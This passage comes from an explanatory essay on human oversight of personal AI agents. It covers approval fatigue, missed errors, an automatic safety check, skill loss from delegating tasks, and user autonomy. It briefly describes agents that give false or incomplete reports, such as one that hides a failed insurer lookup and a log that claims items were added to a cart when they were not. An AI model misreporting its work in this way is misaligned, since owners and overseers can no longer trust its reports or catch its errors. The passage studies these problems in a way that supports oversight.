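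People stop checking partly because, as an agent becomes more reliable, they find fewer errors for the same effort. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to what they expect to gain from it and how much effort it takes to look. If reviewing one of an agent's actions takes 30 seconds and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, a person finds, at best, one error for every 25 minutes of checking. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, each error takes more than four hours to find. At 50 actions a week, errors are ten weeks apart on average, and most people will have stopped checking by then.

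*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that how much people's minds wandered did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so boredom with a reliable machine is probably not the only reason people stop checking.

People also become less careful with AI tools when the tools work well. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users. One described checking an AI system's work at first and then deciding to "let it do it". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. To see how long this caution lasts, the researchers had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code visibly failed a test, and sometimes it passed the test but contained a hidden error.

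When a hidden error came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small, and some errors were much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Wang and colleagues also found incidents in which supervision lapsed while the agent still seemed to be working as expected.

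### An experiment with a daily assistant

The most relevant experiment on household tasks is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an AI agent as a daily assistant. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than today's. It wrote a numbered plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

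Three of the six plans were correct and three were flawed. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. In the table, the "trusted" column covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans, and the last four columns show how often the agent reached a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted it (%) | Correct with no involvement (%) | Planning only (%) | Execution only (%) | Both (%) |
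|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 84 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 94 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Booking flights | Correct | 86 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |

On average, these people trusted both the flawed and the correct plans about 87% of the time, so their trust was almost unrelated to whether a plan was any good. He and colleagues think the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly laid out and covered most of what the task required.

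Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan still led to a correct result 78% of the time. The currency plan was a clearer failure. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so the agent left one out. The task never succeeded without an edit to the plan, but a person who didn't know about the one-action limit had little chance of spotting this technical flaw.

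Letting people edit the plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but broke some plans that had been fine, most clearly in the alarm task. Letting people step in during execution helped with the Japan trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, but more than three-quarters of the people who could correct it still ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, the groups' average success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, with no clear difference between them. Neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate, and both took more mental effort and left people less confident.

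A current model would write fewer flawed plans, but they would also be more convincing, so people may be no better at catching them. The participants had little at stake, since a correct result earned them a bonus of only £0.05. People spending their own money might check more carefully.

A small study on real websites found something similar. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had employees of a large technology company ask an agent how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those users noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. In a follow-up, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

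### How approval habits change

The best long-term records come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at that time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

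Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, describing experienced users as not intervening much more often. Either way, the finding is almost entirely about coding. A programmer can test code before releasing it and can stop an agent halfway through a long job, but a personal agent buying the wrong ticket has usually completed the purchase before anyone notices.

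Newer data from the same company cast more doubt on human approval as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But the company also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

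Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so it benefits from a low human score. The testers also worked in an environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Their lack of personal risk might explain why so few refused, but it doesn't as easily explain why refusals became rarer during the session.

The same drift appears in ordinary work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell over roughly the same months. Some of the extra approval may have been deserved because the agents had improved, but the researchers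 had no measure of code quality to check this.

Some people stop reviewing approval requests because there are too many or they can't understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said that time pressure, fatigue or too much information sometimes led them to skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early.

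*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver must judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, follow the plan and remember what the agent has already done. A parent approving a summer camp booking from a supermarket queue can do very little of this.

OpenAI and Meta don't appear to have published similar figures for Dots or Muse. People at home probably get fewer requests than programmers do, which should slow the fatigue, but they may also know less about what they are approving. In Dissanayake's study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, though each of those groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Someone who has renewed a passport before may therefore judge an agent's passport application better than someone who has used agents for a year.

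### What missed errors add up to

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a week and gets 2% of them wrong. That is one error a week, or 52 a year. If the person catches a share c of the errors before they do harm, the number that slip through in a year is

missed errors = 50 × 52 × 0.02 × (1 − c)

The table also shows a better agent that gets only 0.5% of its actions wrong, or 13 a year.

| Share of errors caught | Missed per year, 2% error rate | Missed per year, 0.5% error rate |
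|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 1 |
| 39% (hidden errors in Dissanayake's study) | 32 | 8 |
| 30% | 36 | 9 |
| 14% (dangerous commands in Anthropic's test) | 45 | 11 |
| 5% (the same test after 50 or more requests) | 49 | 12 |

A better agent can leave its owner with more undetected errors if the owner checks its work less carefully. Someone who catches 90% of a weaker agent's mistakes misses about five a year. If they switch to the better agent and catch only 30%, they miss about nine. They would have to catch at least 60% to avoid missing more than before. The better agent still makes far fewer errors in total, and its owner spends less time checking and repairing.

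The count treats all errors alike, though most are minor. Thirty-six missed errors a year at $5 each cost $180, while one lapsed home insurance policy could cost more than all the agent's other errors combined. The two catch rates taken from coding tests may also differ from the rates at which people catch errors in bookings and bills.

People can't easily tell when they have missed an error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, so time was a better guide than confidence. They also tended to say they had checked more thoroughly than usual on the tasks where they found the error. A person deciding whether to approve something expensive may therefore learn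 more from asking how carefully they have checked it than how sure they feel.

### When the agent's own report is wrong

Even a careful reader can miss an error if the agent's report conceals it. Some reports are false, like those that helped persuade OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, and others leave out an obstacle the agent ran into. For example, an agent comparing car insurance from six insurers might find one website down and recommend the cheapest of the other five quotes without mentioning the missing one. Every sentence in the report is true, so rereading it won't reveal the omission. The owner would have to ask which insurers the agent couldn't reach.

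A report's format affects whether people notice such gaps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge an agent's finished work from three kinds of summary: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with linked screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two formats made the result look more certain than it was. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 65% of the time with the checklist and 39% with the flowchart, although the tasks differed between formats.

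Agents also make simple mistakes in their reports. In an earlier test by the same team, one participant ordered a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

False reports weaken every check that relies on them. Suppose a quarter of an agent's errors come with a report that conceals them, and the owner catches 90% of the rest. The overall catch rate falls to 67.5%, and the owner misses 17 of the first agent's errors a year instead of about five.

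### Ways to catch more errors

Some evidence supports asking for fewer but more important approvals. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. People apparently pay more attention to a plan, though some may reject one because they have changed their minds rather than because they have caught an error. Participants in He's study also accepted flawed plans and made good ones worse. An agent should therefore use its few questions to ask about things the owner knows better than it does, such as the dates, the budget and who is coming.

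Software can check some of what people don't. In the test where people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89%. In October the company announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at places they shouldn't reach, and the evidence that it works comes from coding. It probably wouldn't catch an assistant booking an appointment with the wrong dentist.

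The evidence that proof of completion helps people check an assistant's work is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expanded their checklist into a display that links each requirement and assumption to a screenshot or a passage of the log. In a test with 12 people, those who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the display and 73% with the log. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green tick marks beside each requirement gave false reassurance, since the agent could tick a requirement it hadn't met.

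The list of assumptions was more promising. Several participants found it useful, and it can reveal a choice the owner didn't know the agent had made, such as whether to look up prices for local residents or for visitors. To confirm that a task is done, an outside source such as a card alert is still safer.

With delayed execution, the agent schedules an action and carries it out later unless the owner cancels it. This gives the owner more time to notice an error. It suits messages, cancellations and bank transfers, but not purchases that could sell out during the delay, such as the last seat on a flight. It doesn't protect an owner who never checks the scheduled actions. None of the experiments described here tested it. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, which suggests that delaying only those would rarely inconvenience the owner. But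 about half of that sample was software work, and an agent that mostly sends messages and makes payments would trigger the delay more often.

Spot checks are better for estimating an agent's error rate than for catching its errors. Someone who fully checks five of the 50 actions each week, chosen at random, will find only about a tenth of the errors. But after 30 weeks they will have checked 150 actions. If the agent got 2% of its actions wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 150 would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. A clean record would therefore be good evidence that the error rate is below 2%, and a reason to check less.

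Finding out what they missed may also make people more careful. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of that improvement. Their confidence remained just as poor a guide to whether they were right.

The most demanding remedy is a prompt that makes people think before they can say yes, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that these prompts can reduce over-reliance but make a system less convenient or satisfying to use. Before buying a flight, for example, an agent could hide its proposal, ask the owner to type the return date, and continue only if that date matches the proposal. If this takes ten seconds, doing it for all 50 actions would take more than eight minutes a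 week and a good deal of patience, but doing it for one or two expensive purchases adds little work. The question has to test something that could be wrong, because He's participants put in extra effort but got no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

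## Whether people lose skills they may need again

People who know how to do a task are better at checking an agent's work on it. They need that knowledge even more if the agent breaks down, its provider raises the price or a website blocks it, and they have to do the work themselves. Critics of AI assistants argue that people who hand over such work gradually lose the ability to do it, and perhaps other abilities.

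### The argument that unused abilities decay

Danaher starts his account of this argument with Whitehead's opposing claim that people gain from doing things without thinking. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), Whitehead compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should wait for the decisive moment. On this view, an agent that pays the gas bill saves its owner's thought for something better.

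The technology writer Nicholas Carr disputes this in *The Glass Cage* (2014). He argues that people's mental abilities weaken without use, leaving them less able to think well at a decisive moment. His evidence starts with the generation effect, a finding from the 1970s that people remember material better when learning it takes more mental work. Later studies found similar effects on understanding and problem solving. Carr concludes that tools that remove this work also reduce memory and understanding.

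Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but he doesn't think this is always a loss. He had repeatedly tried and failed to track his spending. Then his bank introduced a tool that categorizes his transactions, charts them and suggests savings. He no longer keeps a mental count of his spending and assumes he has become worse at it, but he saves more money each month. He argues that Carr can make a general case against assistants only by showing that the decline spreads beyond the delegated task or destroys something valuable enough to make life much worse.

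Carr argues that the decline spreads. He thinks the internet has already left people too distracted for serious thought, and that assistants add to the damage. Danaher takes this as a reason to choose assistants carefully but not to refuse them. He suggests avoiding an assistant if the task is worth doing for its own sake, the decline is likely to be widespread and the practical benefits are slight. Hardly any life administration meets all three conditions.

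Danaher's budgeting tool showed him where his money went, and he says it made him more aware of his spending. But an agent that pays every bill and reports only problems could make people less aware of their spending, as automatic payment seems to have done with Sexton's electricity customers.

Delegating life administration can leave people less able to manage it themselves in three ways. They can lose a skill, such as filling in a tax return. They can lose track of what they owe, to whom and by when, even though they still know how to pay a bill. Or they may never learn a skill because an agent has always done the work. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, calls this "never-skilling" and distinguishes it from deskilling, which affects abilities people already have.

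### What reminders do to memory

Research on reminders comes closest to life administration. Writing down an appointment is a form of cognitive offloading, using something outside the head to reduce mental work. Psychologists call it intention offloading when the aim is to remember to do something later. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies in which 50 to 70% of everyday memory failures involved forgetting to do something, rather than forgetting a fact or a name.

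In the main laboratory task, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember to drag a few of them to a different side. They can set a reminder by moving one of these circles close to the correct side in advance. In one experiment, people forgot about 45% of these circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

People also tend to set more reminders than they need. To measure this, the researchers offer 10 points for each item remembered unaided and fewer for each item remembered with a reminder. Someone who remembers 55% of items unaided averages 5.5 points per item. If reminders let them remember everything, they score higher with reminders only when each item remembered that way is worth more than 5.5 points. People often choose reminders even when the items are worth less than that, partly because they underestimate their memory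 and partly to avoid effort. They also tend to stick with whichever method they used before.

This bias is mostly harmless in daily life, because an unnecessary calendar alert takes a few seconds to set and dismiss, while a missed tax deadline can cost hundreds of dollars. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* found that people came closer to the best mix when researchers emphasised the drawbacks of reminders, but few households would gain much from setting fewer.

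Using reminders doesn't seem to weaken memory, at least in the short term. In one experiment in the review, people who had used reminders did no worse afterwards when they had to rely on memory. Gilbert and colleagues consider fears of long-term decline overstated because those fears are based only on short-term evidence, but short experiments can't rule out such a decline either. They also point out that avoiding reminders has drawbacks. For example, an older person who believes in "use it or lose it" may avoid reminders and forget more as a result.

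People can still do badly when a reminder they were counting on fails to appear. In *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026), 320 students learned pairs of words. Whenever the first word of a pair appeared during a later task, they had to press a key and type the second. Before the main round, some students were told that on-screen reminders were certain to appear, some that there was a 50% chance, and the rest were told nothing about reminders.

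Students who were promised reminders and got them responded correctly 76% of the time. When the researchers withheld the promised reminders, students responded correctly 15% of the time, compared with 29% for similar students who had never expected any. Dupre and Ball call the difference between 15% and 29% suggestive because the statistical evidence for it was weak. They found much stronger evidence that students who were certain of getting reminders thought about the word pairs less during the wait. In spot checks, these students were thinking about the pairs about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who expected no reminders.

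These results are consistent if people who trust a reminder can still remember things in general but don't bother to remember the particular item. A household that relies on an agent may therefore lose track of its affairs well before its members lose the skills to manage them.

An experiment with a real errand supports the same conclusion. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked 152 students in Portugal to email a researcher at 7 p.m. two days later. The students had to rely on memory, set a reminder such as a phone alarm, or schedule the email to go out automatically.

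| Method | Sent on time (%) | Times they recalled thinking about it | Confidence that it would be sent (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 37 | 5.8 | 65 |
| Reminder | 84 | 3.5 | 89 |
| Scheduled email | 92 | 2.6 | 93 |

The scheduled email is the closest of the three to a standing instruction. It worked best, and the students who used it thought about the errand least. But four of the 51 scheduled emails did not go out on time, possibly because of scheduling or system errors, and the researchers don't report whether those students noticed. Someone who has stopped thinking about a payment is less likely to notice that it never went out.

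An outage could also disrupt important tasks more than minor ones. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were much more likely to set reminders for valuable items than for minor ones. If the reminders fail, people may remember only minor tasks, such as returning library books, and forget important ones, such as paying the mortgage.

### Skills people already have

Carr also relies on puzzle experiments by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues at Utrecht University. People solved a version of "missionaries and cannibals", where players must get everyone across a river without breaking rules about who may be left together. The program greyed out forbidden moves for some players, while the others had to work them out. *Does context sensitivity in the interface help* (2004) reports that players without this help knew the rules better afterwards and reached fewer dead ends.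 But *Can more help be worse* (2004) found that the help had little effect on performance and that everyone learned to solve the puzzle quite well.

Danaher mixes up the two groups when he retells the experiment, but he mentions a follow-up eight months later in which the group that had done better still remembered the solution better. According to Usability Post's *The Dark Side Of Usability* (2011), van Nimwegen ran similar tests with programs for planning conferences and ferry trips, tasks closer to the work of a personal agent. People who used the more helpful programs relied on them too much and never fully grasped the problem.

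These experiments show that help can hinder learning something new. Neither they nor the generation effect shows that people lose skills they already have. Carr's argument about decay needs evidence from people who were competent before they got the tool.

Research on satellite navigation provides a little evidence on whether people lose skills they delegate. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. Only 13 drivers were tested again three years later, and among them, those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. That sample is too small to establish much, and the researchers did not control who used GPS, so something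 else may have caused the decline.

The most worrying figures come from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study of doctors in several centres who began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations afterwards. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is still worrying because these were trained professionals doing familiar work.

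Such doctors practise constantly, so they have a lot of skill to lose. Someone who renews a passport once a decade has very little, and has to look up the rules each time anyway. Skill loss is more plausible for frequent work that takes judgement, such as managing a tight budget or keeping accounts for a small business.

### After AI help is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiments on losing access to AI. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant running on GPT-5 beside the questions. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the assistant the solutions in advance, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers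 removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI (%) | Solved: never had AI (%) | Skipped: had AI (%) | Skipped: never had AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

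The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before any help was available, and the gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first. The difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance in that experiment, though it was clearer in the other two.

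How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort.

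Other experiments also find harm in some cases but not in others. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered results by 17% in a later exam taken without the tutor. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. In another trial, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, while those without it scored 67%.

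*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two experiments with opposite results. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant improved later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

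In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people used AI to find the root cause of a problem and then answered questions about it alone. Having used AI did not detectably worsen their answers, and people with less education did slightly better after using it. But the questions came immediately afterwards and covered the same problem, so they did not test a lasting skill.

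People seem to keep more of a skill when they do more of the thinking themselves, so users of personal agents, which are designed to take over whole tasks, may be at particular risk of losing skills. Doing well with AI is also a poor guide to how someone would manage alone. In the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI systematically overstated how well they did after it was removed.

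### How far this applies to paying bills

Paying most bills takes little reasoning. The payer has to know that the bill exists, have the money and be able to log in, so the experiments on reminders are more relevant here than those on fractions. Tax returns, benefit forms and insurance comparisons are more like the school tests, because people have to understand rules and apply them to their own case.

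The results on giving up may apply more widely than those on solving problems, because much of life administration consists of staying on hold, rereading an unclear letter or asking an office to look again. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than it used to. If so, someone who has used an agent for a year may abandon an insurance claim they would once have pursued.

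However, participants in these experiments had no financial incentive to answer the fraction problems, whereas people facing a late fee have a reason to persist. The researchers also tested participants within minutes of taking the assistant away, and some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed or needed time to adjust. None of these experiments removed a personal agent from a household that had relied on it for months, which would be the most relevant test.

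### People who never learn

School experiments are more relevant to young adults who get an agent before ever filing a tax return or disputing a bill. They have no earlier skill to fall back on and may find it harder to check the agent's work, as the beginners in Dissanayake's programming study did.

Some young people already feel dependent on AI. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, recruited through an online research platform and a newsletter for interns. It asked them how far they agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, what dependence meant to them and how they used the tools. It also used items from existing scales of AI dependence.

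Seventy-four participants, or about a quarter, somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. They typically used them several times a day, while the other participants used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. Some participants described using AI to get through a maths class, choose a restaurant or make decisions about work and health. One programmer felt their coding skills had begun to decline because they now spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Others had started to doubt whether they could manage without a chatbot.

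Milton and colleagues asked people how they felt but did not test their abilities, and people can misjudge whether they have lost a skill. Even participants who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales, such as that they relied too much on chatbots. The researchers conclude that the scales don't measure what young people mean by dependence, but participants may also have used the word loosely. The survey covered chatbots, so it provides little evidence about agents that pay bills and book appointments.

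### A month without the agent

People can find out how well they would manage by trying it. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people regularly with their AI switched off. They calculate the change in unaided performance as

drift = (Q₂ − Q₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are a person's scores at times t₁ and t₂. A negative result means that the person is getting worse. The paper tries out its measures only in a computer simulation, but the idea is easy to apply at home:

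1. Before looking anything up, write down every regular bill, whom it goes to, roughly how much it is and when it is due.
2. Compare the list with the past year's bank and card statements, since a single month would miss annual bills such as insurance.
3. Handle one month's bills without the agent, leaving existing automatic payments at the bank in place to prevent late fees. For those, find the amount and work out how to pay or change it by hand.
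4. Note which tasks needed help and why.

If someone lists 9 of their 12 bills this year and 6 of 12 next year, the drift is (0.50 − 0.75) / 1 = −0.25 a year. A small change may only mean that the bills are different, and taking the test gives people practice. The reasons a person needed help are probably more informative than the score. Someone who forgot that a bill existed needs a regular summary they can read without the agent, while someone who knew about it but couldn't pay it needs practice or working login details.

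The value of the full test depends on how likely the agent is to fail and how much harm that would do. Danaher points out that total disconnection is rare, so preparing for it may waste effort. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of losing the agent for a month, which would cost an unprepared household $200 in fees and time and a prepared one $50. Preparation then saves an average of 0.10 × $150 = $15 a year. If handling bills by hand for a month takes two extra hours, the test costs $40 at $20 an hour and pays for itself only if the chance of losing the agent is above about 27%. Writing and correcting the list takes perhaps 20 minutes, or about $7, and probably provides most of the benefit. A household that could lose its home or insurance over a missed payment has more reason to do the full test.

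Someone who has never done a task has no earlier test score for comparison. They could do their first tax return themselves and ask the agent to explain each section. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the people who used the assistant this way gained most. The first-time filer can then hand over the next year's return with a better idea of what a correct one looks like.

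## Whether people stay in charge of their own lives

Someone could keep every skill needed to run a household and still lose control of their life if an AI assistant decides which invitations they accept and which plans they drop. Philosophers discuss this as a question of personal autonomy, which means people directing their lives by reasons and goals they accept as their own. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues see a tension in assistants that act with little human involvement. Users may delegate only tasks and stay in control, or they may end up handing over the decisions too.

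### The autonomy argument

Danaher sets out the argument in three steps:

1. People need autonomy and responsibility for a meaningful, happy and fulfilled life.
2. Widespread use of AI assistants undermines both.
3. Widespread use of AI assistants therefore makes life less meaningful, happy and fulfilled.

He accepts the first step and focuses on the second, which critics can defend in two ways. One is to argue that an assistant weakens the link between what a person chooses and what happens. In Danaher's example, someone tells their partner they did the vacuuming, when a robot did it on a timer. They can take credit for buying the robot but not for cleaning the floor. Danaher thinks this is fine for some tasks, and few people take pride in having paid the gas bill. The weaker link matters more for things a person wants to have done themselves, such as organising a parent's eightieth birthday.

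The other defence is that an assistant shapes people's choices. When Danaher wrote in 2018, assistants mostly made recommendations, and people decided whether to act on them. A personal agent can narrow the options and then act on one, so both concerns apply to it.

Danaher takes two versions of the second concern from other writers. One comes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, who distinguishes tools that train an ability from tools that replace it. Skilled abacus users can still calculate well without the abacus because they have learned to picture it, whereas relying on a calculator does not make people better at arithmetic without it. Krakauer thinks AI assistants are more like calculators and that they replace judgement. He compares their users to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who ate the lotus and no longer wanted to go home.

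The technology critic Evgeny Morozov uses the phrase "invisible barbed wire" to describe how systems that predict what people should do confine them to a space they didn't choose. People don't notice, he argues, because they still feel free to go anywhere. It is hard to check either writer's claim by asking people how they feel, since both describe people who feel fine. Danaher looks instead at what autonomy requires.

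### An agent that protects a novel

Suppose a writer tells her agent in January, "I want to finish my novel this year, so protect my time," and the agent starts declining invitations for her. She can check this arrangement against three conditions for autonomous choice that Danaher takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

The writer's choices must rest on reasons she can understand. Danaher doubts that assistants often threaten this condition, even when nobody can explain how the software reached its advice. A person can still have a good reason to follow the advice, such as that it has worked before. He sees a serious problem only if deferring becomes completely automatic. That may happen sooner than he expected, given how quickly the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped refusing dangerous commands. The writer also understands her general reason but may not know how the agent applies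 it. If the agent declines her sister's invitation to Sunday lunch to protect her time for the book, she can't tell whether she agrees unless she hears about the invitation.

Raz's second condition is an adequate range of worthwhile options. Danaher thinks assistants can help with this because people face far more films, books and products than they can compare, although the evidence that too much choice paralyses people is mixed. But an agent that declines invitations to keep her evenings free can reduce her options, because a film she skips is still available months later, while friends stop asking. If eight friends each invite her once a month and give up after three refusals in a row, all eight will have stopped after three months of the agent declining.

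The third condition is independence from coercion and manipulation. Nobody is threatening the writer, and Danaher expects open coercion by assistants to be rare and fairly obvious. He worries more about nudging, which means arranging options to make people more likely to pick a particular one. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls the AI version "hypernudging", because software can keep rearranging a person's options as it learns what works on them.

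Danaher replies that outside forces have always shaped what people want, and that no way of presenting options is neutral. He points out that the Church had an enormous influence for centuries over the choices open to ordinary Europeans. That's fair, but parishioners generally knew that the Church wanted something from them. A writer whose agent sorts her messages into "important" and "other" may not realise that the agent has made a choice for her. Danaher does take commercial motives seriously, and the agent's provider might, for example, earn more if she ate out.

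He advises users to consider whether their options are overwhelming and whether the motives or power of the company behind the assistant are objectionable. A user with few options who distrusts the company should probably avoid the assistant, while one with many options who trusts the company has little to fear. The cases in between take judgement. Someone with eight friends doesn't have an overwhelming number of invitations, so by this rule she needs to trust the company before letting its agent answer them.

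### Would she endorse it?

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin offer a different test, in which autonomy depends on whether what people want matches what, on reflection, they want to want. On Thursday evening the writer wants to go to the pub, but she also wants to be someone who stays at home and finishes a book. If she stands by the second wish on reflection, an agent that declines the pub is serving her own goal. It may even make her more autonomous, much as leaving her phone in another room would.

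The problem is that delegating to an assistant can itself lead a person to endorse the arrangement. After six months of quiet evenings, she may say she is perfectly happy because she has got used to having no alternative. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation, and *Human autonomy at risk* (2024) lists it among the threats from AI that have received much less attention than online manipulation.

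Danaher argues that people are the final authority on whether an option they chose has made them happy. But the writer can't compare the evenings she had with dinners she never heard about. A better test would be to show her everything the agent declined and ask what she would have accepted. If she would have gone to two of 30 events, the agent is probably doing what she wants, but if she would have gone to 15, it is following a plan she has largely given up.

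An agent that silently declines invitations therefore does badly on both tests. It can reduce her options without her knowledge, and it doesn't give her the information she needs to decide whether she endorses the result. The same agent does much better if it follows a clear rule and gives her a weekly list of the invitations it declined.

### Guardian angels

People managing their own affairs sometimes act without careful thought. They answer emails while angry, sign contracts without reading them and agree to things because they are tired. Paperwork can itself reduce autonomy, as Herd and Moynihan argue in their work on public benefits. An assistant that deals with some of these problems could give people more control over their lives.

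*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes five tools meant to help people make decisions they would endorse. The one closest to a personal agent is the "guardian angel", which watches for actions its user may seriously regret. Forethought presents the idea as a rough note and reports no tests of it.

Suppose the writer is about to send her editor a furious email at 11:40 p.m. A guardian angel would work in three stages:

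1. **Gathering context.** The system reads the draft, the recipient, recent messages, earlier commitments and how busy the calendar is. Forethought wants this information to stay on the user's own device where possible.
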